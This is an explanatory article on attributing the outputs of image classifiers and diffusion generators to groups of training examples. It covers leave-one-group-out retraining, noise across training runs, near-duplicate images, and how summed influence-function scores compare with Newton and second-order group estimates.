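# Attributing image generators and classifiers to groups of training examples

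## What does it mean to attribute an output to training data?

Training data attribution estimates how much different parts of a machine-learning model's training data contributed to a given output. That output could be a classifier's label for a photograph, such as "cat", or a new image of a cat from an image generator. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) divides the task into three choices: which model behaviour to explain, which units of training data to score, and how to measure the data's influence on that behaviour. Most methods use instance-level attribution, which scores each training example separately. Group-level attribution gives one score to a whole set of examples, such as all images in one style or by one artist.

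Suppose someone asks an image generator for a Cubist picture of a cat. We can ask whether a particular Cubist painting in the training set affected the result, whether the Cubist images as a group did, or whether the cat images did. To state these questions exactly, we need to know roughly how the models learn.

### How the models learn

An image classifier is a network that maps an image's pixels to a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training starts from random weights. The network processes a small batch of labelled images, a loss function measures how far its probabilities are from the correct labels, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a typical small recipe. They train a small network on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard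 set of 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. The network passes through that half 24 times in batches of 512, for about 1,200 updates. They also randomly flip and shift the images and blank out parts of them. Chance enters training through the starting weights, the order of the images and these random edits.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training procedure takes a real image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ (usually from 1 to 1,000) and mixes the image with random noise $\varepsilon$:

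$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network predicts the noise from the mixture, and its loss is the squared error $\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon\rVert^2$, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the network's predictions. It does not look up stored images, so a training image can affect the new picture only through the weights $\theta$.

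The letter $c$ stands for text. In a text-to-image model, every training image has a caption, and the network receives the caption along with the noisy image, so its prediction depends on the words. When someone uses the finished model, their prompt takes the caption's place. Each training example is therefore an image and its caption, so removing the Cubist images also removes the captions that describe Cubism.

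### Training with and without

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of training images as influential for a generated picture if a model trained from scratch without them can no longer reproduce the picture. Influence is a matter of degree, so researchers choose a number that describes the model's behaviour, such as a classifier's loss on one test image, and compare it with and without the data.

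For a generator, the choice of what to measure is less obvious. A diffusion model implicitly assigns a probability to every possible image, and we want to know how far the probability of the cat picture falls when the Cubist images are removed from the training data. Computing the exact probability takes a lot of computation, so *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the logarithm of the exact probability. The method adds noise to the finished picture at many levels, checks at each level how closely the network's denoising step matches the ideal one, and adds up the mismatches. The ELBO is high when the mismatches are small, which roughly means that the model is good at removing noise from this particular picture.

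Murata and colleagues compared the ELBO with estimates of the true probability on 2,048 generated CIFAR-10 images. Changes in the two had a correlation of 0.82, and the most influential class was the same under both measures for 68% of the images. Some of the disagreement comes from numerical errors in the probability estimates, but the ELBO is clearly an approximation.

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, write the two comparisons in the same form:

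| | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-group-out (LOGO) |
|---|---|---|
| Data removed | one example $z_i$ | a whole group $G_j$ |
| Score | $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal{A}(D)}\,g(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\mathcal{A}(D\setminus\{z_i\})}\,g(\theta')$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal{A}(D)}\,g(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\mathcal{A}(D\setminus G_j)}\,g(\theta')$ |
| For the cat picture | Did this one painting matter? | Did the Cubist images matter? |

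Here $D$ is the training set, $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, including its randomness, $g$ is the chosen number, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training runs. If $g$ is the ELBO, a positive score means that the data helped the model account for the picture. If $g$ is a loss, the sign flips, since a lower loss is better. Scores from LOGO retraining form the retrained reference, which serves as the ground truth for estimates that need less compute. Methods for making these estimates include influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of removal, and machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

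The averages in the formulas matter because the same data can yield a different model each time it is used for training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore treats training as a random draw. A difference between one model trained with the Cubist images and one trained without them may come from the images or from randomness in training. Vary and colleagues trained their classifier on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, 40 times each. For the median test image, the variance from the random seed was 3.4 times the variance from the choice of half. Two random halves differ by about 12,500 images, so the effect of a single image would be far harder to detect.

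Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, found the same problem in a face generator. In flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, the network learns the velocity that carries noise towards an image. They sorted the training faces into twelve groups, removed one group at a time and retrained. When they repeated this with different seeds, two rounds agreed on the most influential group only 25% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, so they averaged over five runs. Murata and colleagues train each LOGO model only once, so their scores still depend partly on chance.

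Averaging takes a lot of computation. In *LoRIF* (2026), an averaged leave-one-out test of just 50 examples on a small language model took 2,550 training runs. But skipping the averaging is risky. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data that look unimportant in one run may matter in the next, so that deleting them hurts performance unexpectedly.

An average also measures something slightly different from what people tend to want to know. As *MAGIC* (2025) points out, it predicts how a newly trained model would behave, but not how the data affected one specific model. An artist who objects to a picture from a particular generator presumably cares about that generator, and answering the artist would require holding the randomness fixed and varying only the data. The average can also hide effects of the data. In a toy regression problem from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one example moved the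 average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

### What counts as a group

Ley and colleagues divide the training set into groups, which may differ in size, so that every example belongs to exactly one group. If each group holds a single example, LOGO becomes leave-one-out. The definition leaves open how to choose the groups, and the choice depends on what someone wants to know.

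The simplest groups are classes, because the labels already exist. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. A group can also contain images in one style, or everything from one data source, such as a website, an archive or a company that licenses pictures. Grouping the works of one artist or the photographs of one person is natural when someone asks for payment or removal.

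When training examples have no labels, an algorithm can group them. Briq and colleagues used k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of clusters, on features from DINOv2, a network that gives similar images similar lists of numbers. Ley and colleagues tried k-means on raw inputs, on a trained model's internal representations, and on gradients. Clustering by gradients groups examples that would change the model in similar ways during training. The clusters have no names, so someone has to look at the images to find out what a high score refers to.

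A dataset with the right labels exists for the Cubist cat. For *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) took 400 photographs of 20 kinds of object and had a commercial service redraw each one in 60 styles, so the "Cubist" images are restyled photographs rather than real Cubist paintings. Including the original photographs, the dataset has about 24,400 images. The first question about the cat picture concerns a single image in this dataset. The second concerns the 400 Cubist images, 20 of which show cats. The third concerns all 1,220 cat images, made up of 20 in each style and 20 original photographs.

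Removing the Cubist group tests something different from removing the cat group. A model without the Cubist group still has 1,200 cats to learn from, so a fall in the picture's ELBO should mostly reflect its style. A model without the cat group still has 380 Cubist images but no cats. The 20 Cubist cats are removed both times, because styles and objects are two separate ways of dividing the same data. Murata and colleagues scored only styles in this dataset, including Cubism, and left overlapping groups to later work, so they did not measure the effect of removing all cats.

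A model trained "without" a group of images may still have learned about their subject or style earlier. Murata and colleagues started each of their text-to-image models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public generator already trained on an enormous collection of captioned images, which almost certainly included many cats and some Cubist paintings. Their score for Cubism measures what 400 images added in a last stage of training. It excludes whatever the generator had already learned about Cubism, because the models trained with and without those images both retain it.

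### Influence and resemblance

*Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) distinguishes visual similarity from influence, though it accepts searching for the training images that most resemble the output as a reasonable baseline. This search requires no retraining. Suppose one Cubist cat in the training set looks almost exactly like the generated one. If the model learned the same features from the other cats and the other Cubist images, it would generate much the same picture without that one, so the lookalike had almost no influence. A Cubist tower, which looks nothing like a cat, may have helped the model learn the style.

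Wang and colleagues measured how far the two come apart. Their generator had trained on MSCOCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated images, they had several methods pick out training images, retrained the model from scratch without those images, and recorded how much the loss on the generated image rose (in thousandths):

| Training images removed | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
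|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Most similar pixels | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Most similar captions (CLIP) | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Most similar image features (DINO) | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Picks of Wang and colleagues' unlearning method | 5.6 | 9.8 |

In the first row, the loss rose by the same 3.5 whether 500 or 4,000 random images were removed, so the missing images are unlikely to have caused the rise. More likely, the loss rose because the picture came from the original model, and any newly trained model fits it a little worse. After subtracting this 3.5, removing the 500 images with the most similar pixels had almost no effect, while removing the images with the most similar DINO features had about 60% of the effect of removing the best picks. Selecting images by caption falls in between, and *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) likewise finds that text alone does better than chance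 but isn't enough.

A similar floor presumably applies to any score that compares the model that made the picture with a single retrained one, including Murata and colleagues' LOGO scores. If so, a positive score alone is weak evidence that a group mattered. Ranking groups against each other is safer, since the floor should be about the same for all of them.

Resemblance is somewhat better at picking out groups. Briq and colleagues used DINOv2 features to compare each generated face with the centre of each of their twelve clusters. The nearest cluster was also the one whose removal changed the face most in 51.6% of cases, compared with 8.3% by chance. The figure fell to 32.2% when they used a single retraining run per cluster, so noise in retraining explains some of the apparent errors. The measure also had an advantage because the clusters themselves were built from DINOv2 features. When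 Briq and colleagues built the clusters with a different network, CLIP, and again used single runs, the measure found the right cluster 18.2% of the time.

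## Why score groups rather than single images?

People who ask where a generated image came from often have a group in mind, such as one artist's work, a class of training images, or one supplier's pictures. Murata and colleagues give copyright assessment, payment to data providers and debugging as reasons for asking. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, add that owners contribute whole datasets in data markets and copyright compensation schemes. A picture agency with 30,000 images in a training set presumably wants one figure for the whole collection.

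The question is about a group, but that doesn't settle how to compute the answer. If single-image scores were reliable and could be added, we could score every picture and sum the scores of the agency's pictures. Lee and colleagues' own method gives each group the sum of its members' scores. So the case for scoring groups directly needs more support than the form of the question.

### Effects too small to measure

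Ley and colleagues argue that removing one example from billions is unlikely to change a model's weights or outputs by a statistically significant amount, so leave-one-out scores "may be ill-defined". They link this to stability and differential privacy, two properties that people often want learning algorithms to have.

A learning algorithm is stable if removing one training example can change the result only slightly. Stable algorithms tend to do about as well on new data as on their training data. Lee and colleagues use a version called deletion stability. Let $U(S)$ be a performance score, such as accuracy, for a model trained on the set $S$. Deletion stability requires that

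$$|U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)|\le\beta(s)$$

for every example $z$, where $s$ is the number of examples including $z$, and $\beta$ never increases with $s$. Researchers commonly assume that $\beta(s)$ shrinks like $c/s$ for some constant $c$. With 50,000 images, removing one can then change the score by at most $0.00002c$. For a class of 5,000 images, we can add up the limits as we remove the images one by one, which gives about $0.105c$, or some 5,000 times as much. These are only upper limits, and a whole class might still have no effect. But they leave room for a measurable effect of the class and almost none for an effect of one image.

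Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single example from the trained model. In its standard form, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, an outcome with a 50% chance when a certain image is in the training set has between a 45% and 55% chance without it. Under strong differential privacy, every single image must therefore have a tiny leave-one-out score. For a group of $m$ examples, the factor grows to $e^{m\varepsilon}$, which is about 22,000 for 100 examples with the same $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee hardly restricts the effect of a large group.

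The effect of a single training image can disappear in the noise of ordinary training, even when the training set is tiny. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with and without each image. For all 250,000 pairs of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. An effect conventionally counts as detectable if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value averaged 0.69 when the starting weights varied between runs, and 0.49 when only the composition of the batches varied. It fell to 0.025 with 150 handwritten digits and fixed starting weights, so the amount of noise depends on the training set-up as well as the number of images. They found some pairs with a consistent effect, but these were rare.

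The leave-one-out formula defines a single image's influence even when measuring it would take too much compute. *f-INE* instead defines influence through a hypothesis test. The model is retrained many times, with some chosen data left out with probability one half each time, and the test measures how easily one can tell from the losses whether the data were included. If one can't tell, the data had no detectable influence. The test works for one image or for a group, and differential privacy limits how well it can succeed for any single example. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that if the randomness is held fixed, even a very small effect has an exact value for that training run. The remaining reason to score groups is that most single-image effects, averaged over runs, are too small to detect with a reasonable amount of compute.

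### Near-duplicates

A single image can also score about zero because other images contain the same information. Suppose a training set contains 20 nearly identical photographs of a lighthouse and no other picture of it. If we remove one, the model can still learn what the lighthouse looks like from the other 19. Each photograph therefore has a leave-one-out score of about zero, but a model trained without any of them cannot draw the lighthouse.

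Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove this for an idealised learner. They divide the training set into sets of interchangeable examples. One example from a set is enough to learn everything the set can teach, and having none of them raises the error by $\rho$. The value of adding example $i$ to a selection $S$ is then

$$g_i(S)=\begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } S \text{ contains no example from } i\text{'s set}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

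Leave-one-out computes this value with all the other examples present, so it is zero for every example with a twin, however large $\rho$ is. Removing the whole set of twins gives $\rho$. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) includes a small case with a classifier trained on a few clusters of points. Removing any one point from a cluster of two or more left the decision boundary unchanged, so only a point alone in its cluster got a nonzero score.

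Bai and Zhi don't claim that their assumptions hold literally for real data. Real photographs are never perfectly interchangeable, so the scores of near-duplicates should be close to zero rather than exactly zero.

I think this is the best argument for grouping, but it works only if all the copies are in the same group. If two agencies each supply ten of the lighthouse photographs, leaving out either agency's photographs changes nothing, so both agencies score zero for the lighthouse. The argument therefore favours grouping by similarity more than grouping by ownership, although payment depends on ownership.

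### The cost of retraining

Leave-one-out retraining needs $n+1$ models for $n$ images: one trained on everything and one for each image left out. With $k$ groups it needs $k+1$. For the classes of CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $k$ is 10. The ten retrainings of Murata and colleagues' small diffusion model, each without one class, took about 207 hours on a single H100 chip, or about 21 hours each. At that rate:

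| | Each image left out | Each class left out |
|---|---|---|
| Models, one run each | 50,001 | 11 |
| Time on one chip | 118 years | 9.5 days |
| Models, 100 runs each | about 5 million | 1,100 |
| Time on one chip | about 11,800 years | 2.6 years |

The last two rows allow for noise. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ trainings. For a classifier's probability of giving the right label, 100 runs give a precision of about ten percentage points, which is far too coarse for most single images. Measuring an effect 100 times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many runs, so the gap between the columns is much wider than it appears in the table.

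However, single images can be scored without retraining once per image. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 4,000 classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. Each classifier was trained on a random 70% of the images. For any one image, they could compare the roughly 2,800 models trained with it to the roughly 1,200 trained without it, so they used every model to score every image. Their error bound is about 3.5 percentage points. The 4,000 models are still about 360 times as many as the 11 needed to score ten classes, but far fewer than the 50,001 needed to retrain once per image.

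Their method measures something slightly different from leave-one-out, since other images are missing too. This helps when an image has one near-duplicate. The duplicate is absent from about 30% of the models, so in Bai and Zhi's idealised setting each of the two would score about $0.3\rho$. With 20 lighthouse photographs, the other 19 are almost never all absent from the same model, so the scores are again practically zero.

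Newer gradient methods further weaken the argument that grouping saves computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the metagradient, which measures how an output would change if each training example counted slightly more or less throughout training. Computing it takes about as much work as training the model. A single metagradient predicts how removing any subset of the data, including any single image, would affect one output, and *MAGIC* reports that such predictions are nearly exact on standard measures. Grouping may therefore save little computation for someone who controls the training run and wants to explain one picture, though someone who has only the finished model cannot retrace its training in this way. The prediction is also linear, so for the 20 lighthouse photographs it adds up 20 effects of about zero.

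### Properties of the whole model

Attribution methods usually explain one prediction at a time, but Ley and colleagues point out that people also want to know which data make a model inaccurate, fragile or unfair. Some of these properties are not sums of contributions from single test images. For example, unfairness can be measured as the absolute difference between a face classifier's error rates for men and for women. One more error on a woman's photograph widens this gap if women already have the higher error rate, and may narrow it if they don't, so the photograph's contribution isn't fixed. Ley and colleagues therefore let $g$, the number whose change we measure, be any function of the model's weights, including a fairness gap.

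This is a good reason to broaden $g$ but not to group the training data, because we can also measure how a fairness gap changes when we remove a single image. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that researchers have already used leave-one-out to check the fairness of algorithmic decisions.

Removing a single training image barely changes a number that summarises a whole test set. Feldman and Zhang removed up to 1,015 CIFAR-100 training images, those with the strongest effects on particular test images. Average test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, a drop of a few thousandths of a percentage point per image removed. Accuracy varied by about 0.3 points between identical runs, so in practice only removing a sizeable group could have a detectable effect on this measure.

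### What a group score hides

We cannot tell from a group's high score which members mattered, and a score near zero may hide large effects that cancel out. When Ley and colleagues put images into random groups of 64, about half the members of even the most important groups had negative individual scores. Deleting a harmful group may therefore remove many useful images too.

Someone also has to decide which images belong in which group. Murata and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by moving 5% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class to other classes and retraining the reference models on the altered groups. Their estimates, which take less compute than retraining, then had the same top class as the reference for 67% of generated images, down from 73%. So a few misplaced images have a limited effect on the estimates. The test does not cover the harder case, in which two people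 define the groups in entirely different ways.

When payment depends on the scores, contributors have a reason to redraw the groups. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) considers payment by Shapley value, a rule that credits each contributor with its average added value over all the orders in which contributors could join. Suppose two suppliers are both indispensable, so each is paid half. If one of them registers as two suppliers, and the model needs all three accounts, each account receives a third and the supplier who split collects two thirds. With leave-one-group-out scores, splitting can instead lower a supplier's score. A supplier who spreads the lighthouse photographs over two accounts gets zero for both.

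Grouping is least useful when a single image made the difference. Feldman and Zhang measure how strongly a training image is memorised by how much a classifier's chance of labelling it correctly falls when that image is left out of training. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they looked for memorised images that also raised the chance of a correct label on some test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images. These involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image. In most pairs the two images looked alike, and where the effect exceeded 40 points, they were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

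These pairs are also exceptions to Ley and colleagues' argument from size, since removing one training image had a large effect on a particular prediction. They involve only 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. But people may well care most about cases like these, such as a generator that reproduces somebody's photograph. A score for the photograph's whole class would be almost no help in finding where the copy came from.

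### Choosing the level

The right unit depends on what someone will do with the answer:

| Purpose | What to score |
|---|---|
| Paying artists or suppliers | everything that each of them contributed |
| Deciding whether to keep or license a data source | the whole source |
| Explaining a bias or weakness of the model | classes, sources or clusters of similar images |
| Correcting wrong labels | single images |
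| Tracing a near-copy of a training image | that image together with its duplicates |

It is debatable whether group scores are enough for finding wrong labels. They make the search faster, and Ley and colleagues think that scoring single images may be unnecessary for this task. But a low group score doesn't show which images are mislabeled, so someone still has to look through the group to find the labels that need correcting.

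Another option is to score groups first, then score single images within the highest-scoring group. For CIFAR-10 this would take 11 trainings for the classes and another 5,000 for the images in the top class, before any averaging. That is about a tenth as many as scoring every image would need. This search would find a single memorised photograph if its class scored highest, but it would miss the lighthouse photographs because each of them scores about zero even within its own class.

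## Can a group's influence be found by adding up its members' scores?

Once every training image has a score, adding up the scores in a group gives an estimate of the group's influence with almost no extra computation. In simple models, these sums often rank groups roughly correctly, but they usually understate how much removing a whole group changes the model. The error is largest for groups of very similar images. For deep networks, the evidence is mixed, and the best results come from random groups.

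### Why the scores add up

The influence function, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s, is the standard estimate of how removing a training example would change a model. We work out how fast the model changes as the example counts slightly less in training, then assume the change continues at that rate until the example no longer counts.

Suppose training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise

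$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and the term with $\lambda$, called regularisation, keeps the weights small. To remove a group $G$ gradually, we multiply each member's loss by $1-t$ and let $t$ rise from 0 to 1. At every $t$ the gradient at the best weights $\hat\theta(t)$ is zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(t))+\lambda\hat\theta(t)-t\sum_{i\in G}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(t))=0$$

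Differentiating with respect to $t$ and setting $t=0$ gives

$$H\,\hat\theta'(0)=\sum_{i\in G}g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss at $\hat\theta$. The matrix $H=\sum_i\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)+\lambda I$ is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the total loss curves upwards as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$ in each direction.

Let $f$ be the number we care about, such as the loss on a test image. By the chain rule, the predicted change in $f$ when we remove the whole group is

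$$\nabla f^\top\hat\theta'(0)=\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in G}g_i=\sum_{i\in G}\nabla f^\top H^{-1}g_i$$

Each term on the right depends on only one member, so the group's score is the sum of its members' scores. We can compute $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ once, multiply it by each example's gradient to get that example's score, and add up the scores for any group. If $f$ is a test loss, a positive score means that removing the group raises the loss.

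The scores add up because we extrapolated from $t=0$, where every example still counts in full. Each member's score is therefore calculated as if the other members were still in the training set. The real effect of retraining without the group need not be additive. The estimate also stops being additive for some choices of $f$. For instance, if $f$ is the total loss on the removed examples, then $f$ changes with the group and each group needs its own calculation.

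### Good rankings, poor magnitudes

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested whether adding up members' scores gives a group's influence on logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of an example's features into a probability. They used five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they built about 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group.

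The researchers tried to choose groups that would make the sums as inaccurate as possible. Some groups shared a feature value or a class, and others were clusters of examples with similar features or gradients. Others contained training examples whose scores for the same test example were all strongly positive or all strongly negative, because these should together change the model a lot. The researchers also included random groups.

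The researchers were surprised that the sums ranked the groups well. The Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The sums usually had the right sign but were too small, often by a large amount.

The exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. This loss curves upwards as the weights move, so a straight-line extrapolation lies below it. The extrapolation therefore tends to underestimate rises in the loss and may overestimate falls.

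The rank correlations may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. The largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and large groups tend to have both larger sums and larger effects. Ranking groups of equal size, such as the ten classes of CIFAR-10, is probably harder.

Later papers sometimes cite this work only for the errors it found. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, list it among papers showing that summing "mismeasures group-level effects". Summing does get the magnitudes wrong, but the main finding of Koh and colleagues was that summing preserved the ranking. The ranking is enough to find out which style affected a picture most, but dividing a payment between artists requires the magnitudes.

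### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also tried groups that arise naturally. In the dataset on chemicals and diseases, the task is to decide whether a sentence claims that a chemical causes a disease. The labels came from 28 labelling functions, rules that either label a sentence or leave it unlabelled. Each group consisted of the sentences that one rule had labelled. These groups overlap, so when $k$ rules had labelled the same sentence, the researchers made $k$ copies, counted each as $1/k$ of an example, and assigned one to each rule.

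The sums ranked the rules almost perfectly by their actual effect on the total test loss. Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. This is partly because each rule can give only one of the two labels, so removing a rule that covers many sentences shifts the balance between the classes, which helps the model on one class and hurts it on the other.

The second case was MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. The model decides whether the sentences in a pair agree, contradict each other or do neither. Crowdworkers had written one sentence of each pair, and the examples from each of the 380 workers formed a group. The rank correlation with retraining was somewhat lower, from 0.77 to 0.86 depending on the genre of text.

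The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the dataset, and had negative influence, which means the model should do better without those examples. The paper is inconsistent about whether retraining confirmed this. Its main text reports that test performance got worse without the examples, while its appendix reports that the examples had lowered performance on many genres and raised it on fiction. The model was weak, with an accuracy of 50.4% on a three-way choice, so the same workers might have a different influence on a better model.

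### What happens with copies

The sums are usually too small because $H$ includes the group's own curvature. The more sharply the loss rises around $\hat\theta$, the less the weights move when the training data changes. Removing the group also removes its share of the curvature, so the weights move further than the sum predicts.

We can correct for this with one step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding a minimum, using the curvature of the remaining data:

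$$\Delta\theta_{\text{Newton}}=(H-H_G)^{-1}\sum_{i\in G}g_i$$

Here $H_G$ is the sum of the members' own Hessians. Koh and colleagues found that this estimate was close to the actual effect of retraining in most of their tests, though less close for the hospital data. But the estimate needs a new matrix inverse for every group, and it isn't additive because the inverse mixes the members' contributions.

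The difference is easiest to see when the group consists of $m$ identical copies of one example. For a linear classifier with two classes, let $f$ be the model's output for a test example before it becomes a probability. The formula then simplifies to

$$\text{Newton estimate}=\frac{\text{sum of scores}}{1-m\,a}$$

The number $a$ is the share of the curvature that one copy supplies in its own direction.

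Suppose the training set contains 100 copies of an image and $a=0.009$. Together the copies supply 90% of the curvature in that direction, and the other images and the regularisation supply the remaining 10%. Removing 10 copies leaves 91% of the curvature, so the effect is $1/0.91\approx1.10$ times the sum. Removing all 100 leaves 10%, so the effect is 10 times the sum. If each copy has a score of 1:

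| Copies removed | Sum of scores | Newton estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 50 | 91 | 1.82 |
| 90 | 90 | 474 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

More than half of the total effect comes from removing the last ten copies. In Bai and Zhi's idealised learner, which learns as much from one example as from twenty, the whole effect comes from removing the last one. The 20 lighthouse photographs would fall between these two cases, depending on how much the model can learn about the lighthouse from other images.

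Better scores for the single images would not solve the problem. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the exact effect for linear regression, where the Newton step involves no approximation. If $A_1$ is the true effect of removing one copy, the effect of removing $c$ copies is

$$A_c=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}\,A_1$$

where $h$ is the leverage of one copy, which plays the role of $a$. With $h=0.009$, removing 100 copies has 991 times the effect of removing one. Adding up 100 perfectly accurate leave-one-out scores would give 100 times.

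These results are about removing examples from a training set. When we add similar examples instead, the sum of their scores tends to be too large, because each new example affects the model less than the one before. This is why some papers describe sums as overestimates and others as underestimates.

### When the ranking fails

If every group's sum were too small by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, but it can change when the factor differs between groups. Suppose group A consists of 100 copies of one image, each with a score of 0.01 and $a=0.009$. Group B consists of 100 copies of another image, each with a score of 0.05 and $a=0.001$. Their sums are 1 and 5, so B seems far more important, but the Newton estimates are 10 and about 5.6, which puts A ahead. Dividing a payment in proportion to the sums would give A 17% of it, compared with 64% under the Newton estimates.

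Koh and colleagues built a dataset on this principle by placing repeated points on two perpendicular axes, which let them choose the correction for each axis separately. The groups then fell on two different lines, and a group with a low sum did not necessarily have a small effect.

In their other, more extreme counterexample, sums and Newton estimates sometimes have opposite signs. Removing a group's curvature can rotate the change in the weights as well as lengthen it. They generated 120 points in 60 dimensions and picked the 120 pairs of points for which the two methods' directions differed most. Then they solved for a test example on which the two sets of predictions were nearly uncorrelated. Both counterexamples are artificial and use the Newton estimate, not retraining, as the standard. They prove that good rankings aren't guaranteed, but they don't show how often bad ones occur.

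*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports a natural case in which summed scores put groups in the wrong order. The researchers trained logistic regression to tell cats from dogs, using 9,600 CIFAR-10 images that a pretrained network had converted into 2,048 features each. They then removed groups containing between 0.1% and 5% of the images. The order was wrong because the relationship between a group's summed score and its actual effect depended on how the researchers had chosen the group.

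They suggest that sums rank groups well in many other datasets because most single examples need a similar correction. The correction factor for a single example is $1/(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its leverage. This factor is always larger than 1, which also explains why sums are too small. The factors matter most when the model has at least about as many weights as training examples.

To correct this, they multiply each example's score by its own factor before adding. The result is still additive and takes little extra computation in models of this kind. It was clearly more accurate than the ordinary sum on all five datasets in their main comparison, including cats and dogs. However, their proof assumes that different examples barely overlap in their effects on the model, and copies overlap completely. For the 100 copies in the table, rescaling raises the sum only from 100 to about 101, whereas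 the Newton estimate is 1,000.

### Adding a term for pairs

Another approach is to keep more of the expansion. For copies, the Newton correction is a geometric series:

$$\frac{1}{1-ma}=1+ma+(ma)^2+(ma)^3+\dots$$

Adding up scores keeps only the 1. A second-order estimate also keeps $ma$. For 10 copies, this gives 1.09, close to the correct 1.10. For 100 copies, it gives 1.9, far below the correct 10, and we would need 22 terms to come within 10% of it.

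Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derive a second-order estimate for any group. Let $p$ be the fraction of the training data in the group and $H_i$ the Hessian of one member's loss. Ignoring regularisation, the predicted change in $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^2}\,\nabla f^\top\Big[(1-2p)\,H^{-1}\sum_{i\in G}g_i+\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in G}H^{-1}H_iH^{-1}g_j\Big]$$

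The first sum is additive. The double sum runs over pairs of members and describes how removing one member's curvature changes the effect of removing another. The factors with $p$ appear because the remaining examples carry more weight once the group is removed. When the group is half of the training set, the additive part is zero and the whole estimate comes from the double sum.

For a single example, the second-order term shrinks like $1/n^2$, so it hardly matters in a large dataset. For a group, it depends on $p^2$, where $p$ is the group's share of the training set. A CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the training set, so $p^2$ is 0.01, compared with $4\times10^{-10}$ for one image.

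The gains were largest for large groups. Basu and colleagues trained logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and removed groups of up to 60% of the data. When they removed half of the data, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was over 55% higher than for the first-order sum. For groups drawn from a single class, the improvement was at least 15% at every size they tried. They measured these effects mainly on one misclassified test image, so the results might differ for others.

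*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the expansion beyond pairs to any order, assuming that third and higher derivatives of the loss are negligible. The higher-order terms give more weight to members whose effects are closer to that of the whole group.

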